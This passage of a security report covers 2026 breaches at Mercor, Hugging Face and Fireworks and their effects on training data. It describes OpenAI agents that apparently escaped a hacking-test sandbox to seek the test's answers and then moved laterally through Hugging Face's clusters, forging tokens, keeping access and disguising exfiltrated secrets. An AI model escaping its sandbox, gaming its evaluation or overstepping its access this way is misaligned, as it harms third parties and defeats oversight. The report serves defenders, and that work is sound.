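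Meta later said it had ended its work with Mercor as part of its security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This seems to contradict Mercor's statement in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it in recent months. Perhaps Mercor was counting only its remaining customers, or does not consider Meta a frontier lab.

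Contractors began suing almost immediately. Lisa Gill, who lives in Hawaii, filed a proposed class action on 1 April, a day after the first press reports, on behalf of more than 40,000 people. Gill alleges that Mercor did not encrypt sensitive data, limit who could see it, watch for suspicious activity or change passwords regularly, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Similar protections were missing in earlier cases, but almost any data breach lawsuit would include these allegations, and Gill's lawyers probably knew little about Mercor's systems so soon after the first reports.

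By late April there were at least seven proposed class actions. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material. Beyond the breach itself, some plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors, shared their data with clients, and used recordings of job interviews to train AI without telling them clearly enough. Mercor denies the allegations and calls them speculative.

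A training-data vendor stores some of the laboratories' secrets, along with the passports, faces and work histories of the people who produce the data. So far, the personal information has been easier to find in the public claims about this breach.

### What a rating guide is worth

The Next Web argues that the more serious loss may be information about how laboratories train their models, such as how they select data and how they tell people to label it. It claims that a competitor can replicate a dataset more easily than the method behind it. Losing this information could be a problem even if the intruders took no datasets.

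A laboratory that orders training data has to explain what it wants. For a project on medical questions, the instructions might cover how difficult the questions should be, which mistakes the current model makes, and how many points an answer loses for failing to recommend a doctor. Reviewers use the same instructions to reject poor work. In reinforcement learning, the points can determine the reward more or less directly, so the instructions describe in readable form what the laboratory is trying to teach.

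These instructions may also be stored separately from the data. TechInformed found help pages in which Mercor tells contractors that projects may use Slack (a messaging service), Airtable and Notion (services for organising tables and documents). A contractor could type every answer into the laboratory's own platform and still ask on Slack what a scoring rule means. The samples Lapsus$ published included what appeared to be Slack data and internal support tickets, according to press reports cited by Nolan. Mercor's explanation that many customers use their own platforms is therefore more reassuring about datasets than about instructions.

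It is less clear that the instructions are worth more than the data. Suppose a laboratory wants a model to review insurance contracts. Four versions of its rating guide give poor results before the fifth one works. It pays for 1,000 rated answers to test each failed version, at $50 an answer, and then orders 20,000 answers with the final guide:

failed versions: 4 × 1,000 × $50 = $200,000

final dataset: 20,000 × $50 = $1,000,000

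On these invented numbers, the dataset is more useful to steal than the final guide. With only the dataset, a competitor saves the $1,000,000 spent on answers and could probably work out much of the guide by reading a few hundred of them. Stealing only the guide would let the competitor avoid the failed attempts, but they would still have to spend the $1,000,000.

The guide becomes more valuable if the failed attempts took months as well as money, or if the competitor can apply the same approach to tax returns, leases and medical records. It may also be more useful than the examples for training a different model, because a laboratory often chooses examples that its own model gets wrong, and another company's model may not have the same weaknesses. A person can read a guide in an afternoon, so a thief who takes only a few files can learn from it.

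However, laboratories do not keep such guides very secret, because they have to show them to everyone who does the work. A large project can involve hundreds or thousands of contractors, some of whom later work for other vendors. A competitor could hire a few of them or apply to join the project. Confidentiality agreements discourage this but are hard to enforce across so many people. Guides also go out of date as models improve.

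Some of the knowledge spreads legitimately through the vendor. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company's work for laboratories and for other businesses draws on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other." Foody also says that developers of open models are adopting capabilities Mercor built for the frontier laboratories. A laboratory that uses a shared vendor has already accepted that some general know-how will reach others, though this does not mean that Mercor passes on any customer's confidential instructions.

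A breach could still reveal things that a former contractor cannot. Each contractor sees one or two projects, while an intruder in the vendor's files might see most of the projects for several laboratories. The list of projects alone could show a competitor which skills each laboratory is spending money on and which it has given up on. The guides would also help someone get poisoned examples past the reviewers, because they describe what the reviewers check.

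The Next Web treats Meta's pause as a sign that the risk to Meta's methods was serious. The pause fits that explanation, but even if Meta only wanted to avoid further losses, it had good reason to stop sending work to a company with intruders in its systems. OpenAI continued its projects with the same vendor. The argument about instructions is plausible, and probably right for some projects, but there is no public evidence that the intruders took any rating guides or that a competitor has used one.

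### The report about Claude Mythos

Information from the Mercor breach also reportedly helped outsiders reach Claude Mythos, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access. If so, the breach's effects extended well beyond Mercor and its contractors.

The evidence for this connection is weak. Mercor does not mention Mythos in either of its June documents, and there seems to be no published technical account of which information the outsiders used or how they got it. Lapsus$ had publicised its haul by the beginning of April, so people could have seen parts of it or heard about them second-hand. Someone who boasts of getting into a restricted system also has reasons to exaggerate how they did it.

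"Information" could also mean several things. A working password for Anthropic's systems would be a serious loss. A description of how Anthropic names its models or where it hosts them for testing would be much less serious, since it might help an outsider guess an address but not get through the login. The outsiders would still have needed a credential, and the important question would then be who held it and why it gave access to Mythos. Being able to query a model is also different from having access to its training data. Until Anthropic or Mercor publishes more, the link between the two incidents is only a possibility.

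### Mercor after the breach

Losing Meta did not do Mercor much visible harm. In July, Foody said the company's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, double the rate four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Mercor pays 60% to 70% of this to its contractors. OpenAI and Anthropic were still customers. In November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025.

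Demand for expert-written data was growing so quickly that Mercor might have done even better without the breach. Laboratories also have few vendors of this size to choose from. Meta had already invested in Scale AI, a Mercor competitor, and could presumably move its work there more easily than other laboratories could.

The laboratories have some power over Mercor. About 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models, according to a financial document that The Information obtained. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises the document in Chinese. If a few of these customers made stronger security a condition of their contracts, Mercor could hardly refuse. They would have to ask about more than Mercor's own logins, because the intruders came in through a library that Mercor did not write. The intruders had altered that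 library using a token stolen by a scanner that Mercor may never have used. Customers of Fireworks had a related problem in October 2026, when intruders entered through another company's machines.

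## Hugging Face, July 2026: from one processing job to internal clusters

The best-documented case of lateral movement towards datasets is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face has published details of how the intruders moved through its systems, while Mercor has not publicly explained how intruders got from one machine to its files. The intruders at Hugging Face were OpenAI's AI agents, which had left an environment that tested how well they could hack. They were apparently looking for the test's answers.

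Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and published a technical timeline on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 reconstructed actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI published a longer report in August, and the two companies' accounts differ in places.

### Datasets that run code

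When someone uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, processing jobs on the company's servers open the files so that visitors can preview the first rows and search the contents. Each job follows a configuration file that the uploader wrote, which specifies where the data is and how to read it.

The agents exploited two flaws in how the jobs followed these instructions. One involved a file format that lets a dataset refer to raw data stored elsewhere. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agents made a dataset refer to sensitive files on Hugging Face's servers, and the job returned the files' contents as if they were ordinary data. This gave the agents passwords and tokens from the job's settings, along with part of its source code, before they had run any code of their own. The other flaw was that the job treated text in a field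 meant for plain text as an instruction, which let the agents run programs inside the job.

Hugging Face had limited the job to fetching data from a list of approved web addresses, and the job had rejected the agents' earlier attempts to make it fetch credentials from an internal address, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026). But the list did not cover files on the job's own disk.

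The agents needed an account to upload anything. OpenAI reports that on 10 July the agents found 14 working user credentials, all with write access, in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Lasso had similarly found tokens on the site in 2023. Accounts are free, so the credentials probably helped the agents mainly by letting them skip registration, rather than by giving them access to anything private.

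Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the first notice, describes data processing as the place "where AI platforms are uniquely exposed". Datasets come in so many layouts that platforms often let the uploader describe how to read one, or even supply a program that does it. A photo-sharing site can read strangers' files with its own code because photos come in a few standard formats. cloudmagazin (2026) notes that an uploader's program runs as soon as somebody loads the dataset, and that this is part of normal use of Hugging Face.

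"Uniquely" is a little strong, since cloudmagazin finds similar features in general-purpose data tools. But companies mostly use those tools to process files from their own staff and suppliers, while Hugging Face processes whatever strangers upload. An AI laboratory that collects public datasets is in a similar position if it runs the uploader's code to load them.

*OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository*, an advisory from Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, tells companies to disable such features or control them tightly. Disabling them would make some unusual datasets harder to use, which is presumably why platforms have kept them.

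### From the job to the host machine

Hugging Face ran each job in a container, an isolated unit that shares a host machine with other containers. It grouped its machines into clusters, each with a control system that starts containers and stores the secrets they need. A job that only reads datasets should have little power over other containers, the host machine or the control system.

The agents first copied the host machine's temporary cloud credentials, which the job could request. With these they could log in to the cluster's control system as that machine. They then requested new tokens belonging to a storage driver, a program that attaches disks to containers, and the control system issued tokens valid for 24 hours.

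The storage driver had permission to start containers anywhere in the cluster, and Hugging Face had no rule blocking containers that control their host. The agents started such a container, took over the host machine and spread to 11 machines in total. They also set their containers to restart if deleted, so deleting them one by one would not have been enough.

After the first break-in, the agents hardly needed another software flaw. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out that nearly every later step used a credential the system was built to accept or a permission it had already granted. Delinea breaks the intrusion into twelve steps and counts ten as reading something stored on a system the agents could already access. In the other two, the agents created tokens with material they had already read. Delinea sells credential-management tools, so this reading suits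 its business, but trackr.live reaches much the same conclusion.

Because the agents controlled the machines, they could access the cluster's stored secrets. On the evening of 11 July they opened a single entry containing 136 keys. According to the timeline, as Delinea quotes it, everything that followed that day and the next "descends from it".

One of the keys admitted devices to Hugging Face's private company network, and the agents used it to register their own devices 181 times. They also found a signing key, which Hugging Face's systems use to prove that an identity token is genuine. With it, the agents could make new tokens at any time, and Hugging Face would have no record of issuing them.

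### One credential for several clusters

The 136 keys also included the credential for an internal tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had given the tool the same credential on several clusters, and by mistake had also given that credential the highest administrator rights. The full path was:

malicious dataset → processing job → host machine → stored secrets → shared administrator credential → several clusters

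The agents used this credential to become administrators of two clusters within one second. According to Delinea, they then reached most of the other clusters that accepted it. OpenAI reports that the tool listed about 54 destinations, but it describes administrator-level access, some of it read-only, to only one connected cluster. In another, it describes a container with control of its host. The companies may be counting differently, since an intruder can have administrator rights over a cluster and only look around.

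A hypothetical company with 12 clusters shows how much separate credentials can help. Suppose an intruder controls one cluster and can read every secret stored there. The number of clusters within the intruder's reach depends on how the company set up its administrator credentials:

one credential shared by all the clusters: 12 of 12

a separate credential for each cluster, stored only in that cluster: 1 of 12

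a separate credential for each cluster, all stored together where the intruder can read them: 12 of 12

The last arrangement gives the same result as a shared credential, because the intruder can read all 12 credentials as easily as one. Hugging Face had both a shared credential and a single entry with 136 keys.

Sharing a credential also gives intruders more places to start, because if each of the 12 clusters stores a copy, a break-in at any of them exposes the rest. Even with separate credentials, an intruder who takes over the access tool may get into all 12, because the tool has to be able to log in to each one. IMDA recommends dividing clusters so that credentials stolen from one machine give only limited access.

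### Why the credential mattered more than the first flaw

The agents had to get into a processing job before they could steal the credential, so the flaws in the job mattered. But those flaws gave the agents much less than the credential did, and the agents could have replaced them more easily. The agents found both flaws within a day, as well as a third that leaked part of a job's memory. If Hugging Face had fixed one of these beforehand, the agents would probably have used another.

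For comparison, OpenAI's report describes an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, that used the same flaw to run code in a different processing job. The agent also obtained the host machine's temporary credentials, but these let it see only that machine and its own container. The control system denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets.

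The agents that got further started with the same kind of host credentials, so the GPT-5.6 agent may have gotten less only because it didn't request the storage driver's tokens. Still, its run shows that an intruder could run code in a job at Hugging Face and get very little from it.

According to trackr.live, the storage driver's permission was the most damaging, while *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an article by the IT company noze, puts more weight on the shared credential. The storage driver's permission gave the agents control of machines in one cluster, and the shared credential let them into the others. Narrowing either would have helped, but if an intruder had taken over the first cluster in some other way, only a separate credential for each cluster would have kept them out of the others.

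These credentials are easier to identify after an intrusion than before one, because a large company has thousands of machine identities, and most of those with too much access never cause trouble. Even so, a company can list every identity with full administrator rights over a cluster much faster than it could find every flaw in its software.

### What the agents could open, and what they took

By 13 July the agents held credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, source code and messaging service. According to the July timeline, the only customer content they opened was five datasets. Judging by their names and files, the datasets seem to have contained challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI models can hack. So they were probably evaluation answers, the borderline category in the first section. Neither company reports a theft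 of training data.

One explanation is that some restrictions held. The agents tried twice to connect to Hugging Face's main production database, but both attempts failed because it accepted connections only from approved network addresses. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and Delinea both report this from the July timeline. Consistent with this, OpenAI says that the agents mapped the production databases and obtained production database credentials, but lists no successful login to the main one. If those credentials were for the main database, the network restriction stopped intruders who already had the password. Mandiant found that the Snowflake customers whose data was stolen in 2024 had no such restriction.

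A smaller internal database was less well protected because its password was in the processing job's settings and had no expiry date. The agents logged in six minutes after they took over the host machine and read operational records about searches of the dataset server. Hugging Face found no sign in its logs that they had changed anything or copied the database in bulk.

The host machine's cloud account also had permissions narrow enough to block every change the agents attempted there, and Hugging Face's systems refused 84 operations on its credential store and cluster keys. The agents had marked the destructive cloud requests as simulations, which report what would happen without doing it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed this and thought the agents were mapping what they could do,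 not trying to break things.

The other explanation for the small loss is that the agents were looking for the answers to a test, and most of what Hugging Face stores was no use to them. An intruder looking for private training data could have used the same signing key to request other private datasets, and it is unclear what would have stopped them. The small loss is therefore only partly evidence of good protection.

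OpenAI's report also describes more copying than the July accounts do. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, which Hugging Face's count excludes because they belonged to the company itself. They also used a token they had forged with the signing key to take a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. Delinea, working from the July timeline, had written that forged tokens were seen reading only the agents' own datasets. The forged tokens clearly worked on other people's data too, though the CyberGym file may well belong to one of the five datasets.

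The agents also tried to get from a code repository to a build job, as in the laptop example in the first section. They proposed a change to a private repository, apparently so that the build system would run it and expose more credentials. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that execution controls blocked the attempt. According to OpenAI, the build system did run code that sent a signal over the network, but nobody merged or released the change. Hugging Face checked its published packages and found no tampering.

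### How the first notice changed

Hugging Face wrote its first notice three days after it cut the agents off. It reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and "several credentials", and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers. By the end of July it had confirmed that the five datasets were customer content, and the credentials turned out to include an entry with 136 keys.

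The notice also said that both flaws let a dataset run code, but the timeline later explained that the first one only disclosed files. A company trying to prevent a similar attack could therefore stop datasets from running code and still leave its secrets readable.

Another correction shortened the reported length of the intrusion. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face revised its wording to distinguish the whole campaign from the time the agents spent inside its systems. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents were inside for roughly two and a half of them. They spent the rest of the time preparing elsewhere.

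Much of the record still comes from the two companies involved. Because they had reasons to play down different things, their accounts are fairly convincing where they agree, as on the main path through the clusters. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but before OpenAI's report came out, noze pointed out that no independent forensic investigation had confirmed Hugging Face's account.

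### An alert that did not wake anybody

Hugging Face's detection software uses a language model to sort through security signals. It connected several weak signs and recognised an attack, but it did not mark the alert as critical, so it did not page the engineers on call. Hugging Face says it lost "precious time" as a result.

The agents entered on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday. OpenAI reports that they went from running code in one job to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. An engineer paged on Saturday afternoon might have stopped them at the first cluster, but Monday morning would have been too late to keep them out of the clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach somebody within minutes on any day.

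Paging an engineer for every warning would not work, because most warnings are false alarms and engineers would start ignoring them. SANS says the agents' early probes each looked too minor to escalate. It recommends planting fake credentials and systems that no honest employee has a reason to use. An attempt to use one is much stronger evidence of an intruder than an odd request from a processing job.

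### Replacing every key

Hugging Face closed the two flaws, blocked its containers from requesting the host machine's cloud credentials and began rebuilding the access tool. It wiped and rebuilt one of its core clusters. It also rotated all the credentials its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agents had never entered.

Rotating every credential took a lot of work but was probably sensible. The agents had disguised the secrets they sent out, and Hugging Face's first search of the logs found only about a quarter of those it later recovered by decoding the traffic. If it had rotated only the keys it found first, most of the stolen ones might have kept working. Aqua Security made that kind of mistake in March, when it left attackers with working credentials for Trivy.

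A signing key can also keep working for a while after it is replaced. Services that check tokens often save a copy of the list of trusted keys, and trackr.live warns that some refresh it only every few hours. Until they do, they still accept forged tokens that have not expired.

The rotation also helped the companies work out what had happened. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its investigation and asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same intrusion.

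### Models that refused to read the logs

Investigators had to interpret thousands of recorded actions, many of them disguised. They tried using commercial AI models, which required submitting large amounts of real attack code, but the models refused much of the work. Hugging Face's first notice did not name the models, but Forlini reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so it did not have to send the attack code or the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider. It says the model helped it do in hours what would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reports that the choice of model attracted more attention than the intrusion itself.

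The commercial models were not clearly wrong to refuse. A request to decode an attack can look the same whether it comes from a victim or an attacker, and Hugging Face itself says its experience is not an argument against safety measures. Providers could approve known security teams in advance, but SANS thinks companies should not rely on such exceptions and should have a tested alternative ready. That seems right for a large company, but a small one may lack the hardware for a model of that size, or anyone who knows how to use it in an emergency.

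Even with a suitable model, the logs were hard to read. SANS notes that they contained the agents' commentary and test code that resembled malware, so investigators had to separate real damage from material that only looked alarming.

### How much speed mattered

Hugging Face described the agents as working at "machine speed". noze gives the number of reconstructed actions for each day:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
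|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Preparation outside Hugging Face |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entry and spread through the clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Private network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and covering tracks |

The busiest day averages about five actions a minute:

7,677 actions ÷ 1,440 minutes ≈ 5.3 a minute

A skilled person can type several commands a minute, but not for 24 hours without a break. The agents could also try several approaches at once and discard the ones that failed, as most did.

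Delinea finds that moving through Hugging Face's internal systems took only 271 of the campaign's actions, or about 1.5%. It argues, probably correctly, that a human intruder could have used the same excessive permissions. Speed and persistence would have mattered more in finding the path, since someone attacking by hand might have given up or moved on to a company with an easier way in.

Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A company might once have tolerated a shared credential because an outsider would have needed weeks to reach it. MalwareTech is more sceptical in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), arguing that the phrase describes a very small share of attacks and that most criminals find it cheaper to buy ready-made services than to build tools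 with AI. That may be true of criminals in general, but defenders still have to plan for fast attacks, including those that happen while the on-call engineer is asleep.

### Exposed logins at four other services

Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the agents also used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts at four other services. According to Delinea, the agents relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another. They only read from the other two, which OpenAI says did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

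OpenAI traced at least one of these logins to a public archive of pasted text. The account's owner may have had no connection with either company, but the agents used the account to store stolen credentials.

The agents also worked from a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet without a login. Modal's platform was not at fault, and neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could have secured that customer's program.

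## Fireworks, October 2026: customer datasets reached through a hosting supplier

Fireworks AI runs open AI models for other companies, so they can use the models without buying hardware. It also trains and tests models for some of its more than 10,000 customers, so it stores some of their data. In October 2026 intruders got in twice, once with stolen internal credentials and once through a company that hosted some of its machines. Fireworks has confirmed that customers' datasets were affected, but those customers are not named in the public accounts of its findings. The best evidence that intruders copied training data comes from one customer, Cursor, which makes a programming tool.

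### The stolen internal credentials

On 6 October, Fireworks found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's two public bulletins about what followed. In the first, Fireworks wrote that the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, which test a model, in a limited number of customer accounts. The settings included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. A job might need such a key to fetch test questions or to have another company's model grade the answers, so a thief who copies the key may be able to get into the customer's accounts elsewhere.

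At that point Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had opened customers' models, datasets or training data. In an update on 9 November, it said the intrusion had affected account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got its internal credentials, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was phishing, an infostealer or a publicly exposed key.

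### The hosting provider

The other intrusion began on 23 October with a security incident at a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research and development machines. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), intruders used the provider to reach those machines the next day and ran an "unauthorized workload", which affected more customer data. Press reports do not name the provider, so Fireworks' account is hard to check against the provider's.

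The intruders reached tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg report, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day and has seen no successful break-in to its customer-facing systems since 25 October, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the company's update.

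It is not known whether secrets from the first intrusion helped with the second. According to Fireworks, the intruders came in through the provider, so they would not have needed them. But the stolen internal credentials could have included a login for the provider, and no public statement rules this out. Fireworks has linked the early October intrusion to a criminal group. Bloomberg reports that Fireworks gave no information about who was behind the later one.

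### Whether the datasets were fine-tuning sets

Reports differ on which intrusion exposed the datasets. Greig mentions them when describing the attack through the hosting provider, while Bloomberg links their exposure to the early October intrusion. Both could be right, since customers lost data in both intrusions.

A "dataset" on a service like this could be a fine-tuning set, a list of test questions, or a batch of prompts for a model to answer overnight. Two details hint that the lost datasets included fine-tuning sets. First, Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets for training and batch jobs, and moved some training work to an isolated environment, though this may only have been a precaution. Second, it reported the loss of incomplete models. If those models were still in training, the intruders were probably close to their training data. But "incomplete"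 could also mean that the thieves copied only part of each file, which fits 杨's description of the lost datasets as fragments.

Fireworks found no effect on its main service for running models or on two other products, one of them for training. 杨 reports that these keep no customer data by default. That default protects a prompt that is processed in a second, but a service that trains on a stored file has to keep it at least until training ends.

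### Cursor's coding traces

Mercor and Hugging Face never confirmed that intruders had copied data meant for training a model, but Cursor has come much closer to doing so. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied data from a storage bucket the two companies shared. The bucket held records of what Cursor's coding agent had done for users, mostly in 2025. Cursor says it was permitted to train models on these records, but does not say whether it or Fireworks had done so.

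The key gave read-only access to a bucket that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. This is close to the arrangement Wiz recommended after Microsoft's leak, and it should have kept the damage small. Fewer than 0.05% of the users whose settings allowed such use had records in the bucket. But a few of the records contained working credentials that Cursor had not removed. Somebody had presumably pasted them into a session or left them in a file the agent read.

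The attacker used those credentials to get into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used. There they found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team. The path was:

key issued to Fireworks → coding records → credentials in the records → Cursor's internal tools → another credential → extension marketplace

Finally, on 29 October, the attacker replaced a popular programming extension with a malicious copy, much as TeamPCP had done with LiteLLM. Cursor removed the copy after about 11 hours and says at most 5,000 users could have received it.

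Unlike in the earlier cases, where credentials led intruders towards data, the training data here itself contained credentials. As with the laptop token, the key could lead to more access than its permissions showed, and only a search of the records for secrets would have revealed this. Cursor has since extended its scanning to more internal data. Removing secrets before sharing the records would also have reduced the risk of the model memorising some of them.

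Cursor blames Fireworks for exposing the key but gives no date for the exposure. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at Cursor, Uber and Notion.

### How a supplier's access becomes a way in

Cursor's attacker moved between companies the way other intruders move between machines. A customer gives its supplier a key, the supplier stores it, and anyone who takes over the right part of the supplier's systems can use it.

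Uber lost driving licence details this way. David reports that the intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read a cloud environment Uber had built for the supplier, and that Uber's alerts did not go off. Alerts for unusual behaviour may well miss a supplier's account reading the files it was set up to read. The breach affected more than 149,000 people, according to *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026). Uber has found no misuse of the data so far, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*. A company might use licences to train or test a model that reads documents, but the reports do not explain why Fireworks had access to them.

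Fireworks began containing its intrusion on 6 October, but the intruder opened Uber's data on 7 October. Uber heard from its supplier on 9 October and cut the data connections. If Uber issued the credential, only Uber may have been able to cancel it, and on 7 October it did not yet know that it should. A supplier that has lost customers' keys therefore has reason to warn them before it understands what happened, even if some warnings turn out to be unnecessary.

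Where possible, Cursor now restricts more of its suppliers' credentials to particular networks, as Hugging Face did for its main database. This would not stop an intruder inside the supplier's network, because the requests would come from an approved network.

A hosting provider can endanger a customer's data without holding a key to it, because the provider runs the machines and can usually restart them, change their settings or attach their disks to another machine. An intruder who takes over the provider's management system may be able to do the same. It is unclear which of these powers the intruders used against Fireworks.

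The risk grows with the number of suppliers, as it did in the earlier example of 500 employees who might be phished. If a laboratory shares data with 20 companies, and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is about 33%. If each of the 20 relies on two suppliers of its own with the same risk, the chance rises to about 70%. Many of these breaches would not expose the laboratory's data, but suppliers often use the same few hosting companies, so one breach can affect several suppliers at once. The laboratory can do little to reduce each supplier's 2% risk, but it has much more control over what each supplier can read.

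### Why development machines hold real data

Production systems serve customers. Engineers build and test new versions on development machines, which could in principle run on invented data, but invented data is often too tidy. A program that handles made-up insurance letters perfectly may fail on a real one with two claim numbers and a scanned signature. The problem is worse for AI, because engineers have to train on realistic data to find out whether a new training method works, and the customer's own examples are the obvious choice.

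Development machines also tend to be less well protected. Engineers need to install software and change settings freely, so they get broad permissions. A company may rent extra machines wherever suitable chips are available, and it usually directs its audits and overnight monitoring at production, where a failure would stop the service. A data copy made for a week's experiment can stay for a year because nobody is responsible for deleting it. Fireworks has not explained why its development machines gave access to customer data, so these are common reasons and not findings about the company.

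If stricter rules require engineers to request approval for each real example, they will find fewer mistakes before customers do. A company could instead remove names and secrets from a small sample, put it on the development machines, and set it to be deleted automatically.

### What Notion learned, and when

Notion sells software for documents and notes, with a built-in AI assistant. Notion used Fireworks to run open models and to sort conversations with the assistant by type, so that companies could see how their staff used AI. People who used the assistant may never have heard of Fireworks, let alone the provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

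On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of Notion's data. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says this turned out to be synthetic test data with no customer information. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted all its data there on 4 November.

Fireworks reported on 6 November that the intruders might have accessed customer data after all, and confirmed the final dataset two days later. That dataset contained transcripts of conversations with the assistant from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. For the vast majority of those workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. But people do put names and passwords into such conversations, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted in.

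Notion cut the connection quickly, but this did little for its customers because it protected only data Notion would have sent afterwards. If the intruders took the transcripts on 24 October, they had them for nine days before Notion received any warning. Notion does not say which intrusion exposed the transcripts, and it describes them as material for sorting, not training.

### Stealing the use of AI models

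Fireworks attributes the attacks to criminals who steal access to paid AI models and resell it, a practice called LLMjacking. The buyer sends prompts through the thief's service, and the victim gets the bill. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) points out that this is Fireworks' own claim. It is plausible, since such a group would want the keys in the evaluation settings and other companies were having similar trouble. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes hackers collecting AI access tokens in the same period.

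Google's security researchers, whom Greig quotes, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves. These are the worst cases, and the thieves presumably earn much less than the victims are charged, because their customers would have little reason to pay full price for stolen access.

### Datasets taken by thieves who wanted computing

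Access to a well-known model is easy to sell because thousands of people want it and can use it immediately. A fine-tuning set of insurance letters is harder to sell because it needs a particular buyer, such as a rival insurer willing to break the law. Thieves who broke in for computing power might therefore copy such a set along with everything else without ever opening it.

The owner can't rely on that. Whoever attacked Cursor found a use for coding records other than training a model, and LLMjacking groups are already good at searching files for keys. Google also reports that some groups now specialise in breaking in and leave the selling to others. A group that sees no value in a dataset could pass it to one that does, or to extortionists like those who stole from Snowflake's customers.

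A thief's motive may also affect whether the theft is discovered. Stolen computing appears on a bill, sometimes within hours, and an unauthorised workload takes up machines that others want to use. A thief who wanted only the datasets could have copied them from the same development machines without running such a noticeable workload.

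## What security guidance and rules ask for, and whether they cover training data

Most of the advice that governments, researchers and AI companies have published on keeping intruders out of AI systems is about a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Detailed advice on training data comes mostly from voluntary government guidance. Legally binding rules protect training data mainly when it contains personal information or is stored on the same systems as the weights.

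### Guidance that starts from the data

The main document about training data itself is *AI Data Security*, the May 2025 guidance whose definition of data security appears in the first section. The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued it with the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

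According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the agencies highlight three risks: weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. Theft is not among them. Drift doesn't require an attacker, since it happens when the world changes and new data no longer resembles the data the model learned from.

The recommendations would still hinder a thief. The agencies advise organisations to classify data by sensitivity, restrict access accordingly, encrypt the data, and use systems that check every request, even one from inside the network. These checks make lateral movement harder. The agencies also recommend cryptographically signing each approved version of a dataset. A signature would have exposed an edit to one of the 14 popular datasets that Lasso could write to, unless the intruder had also stolen the signing key.

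CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, but does not require them to. An AI laboratory without government contracts may not belong to any of these groups.

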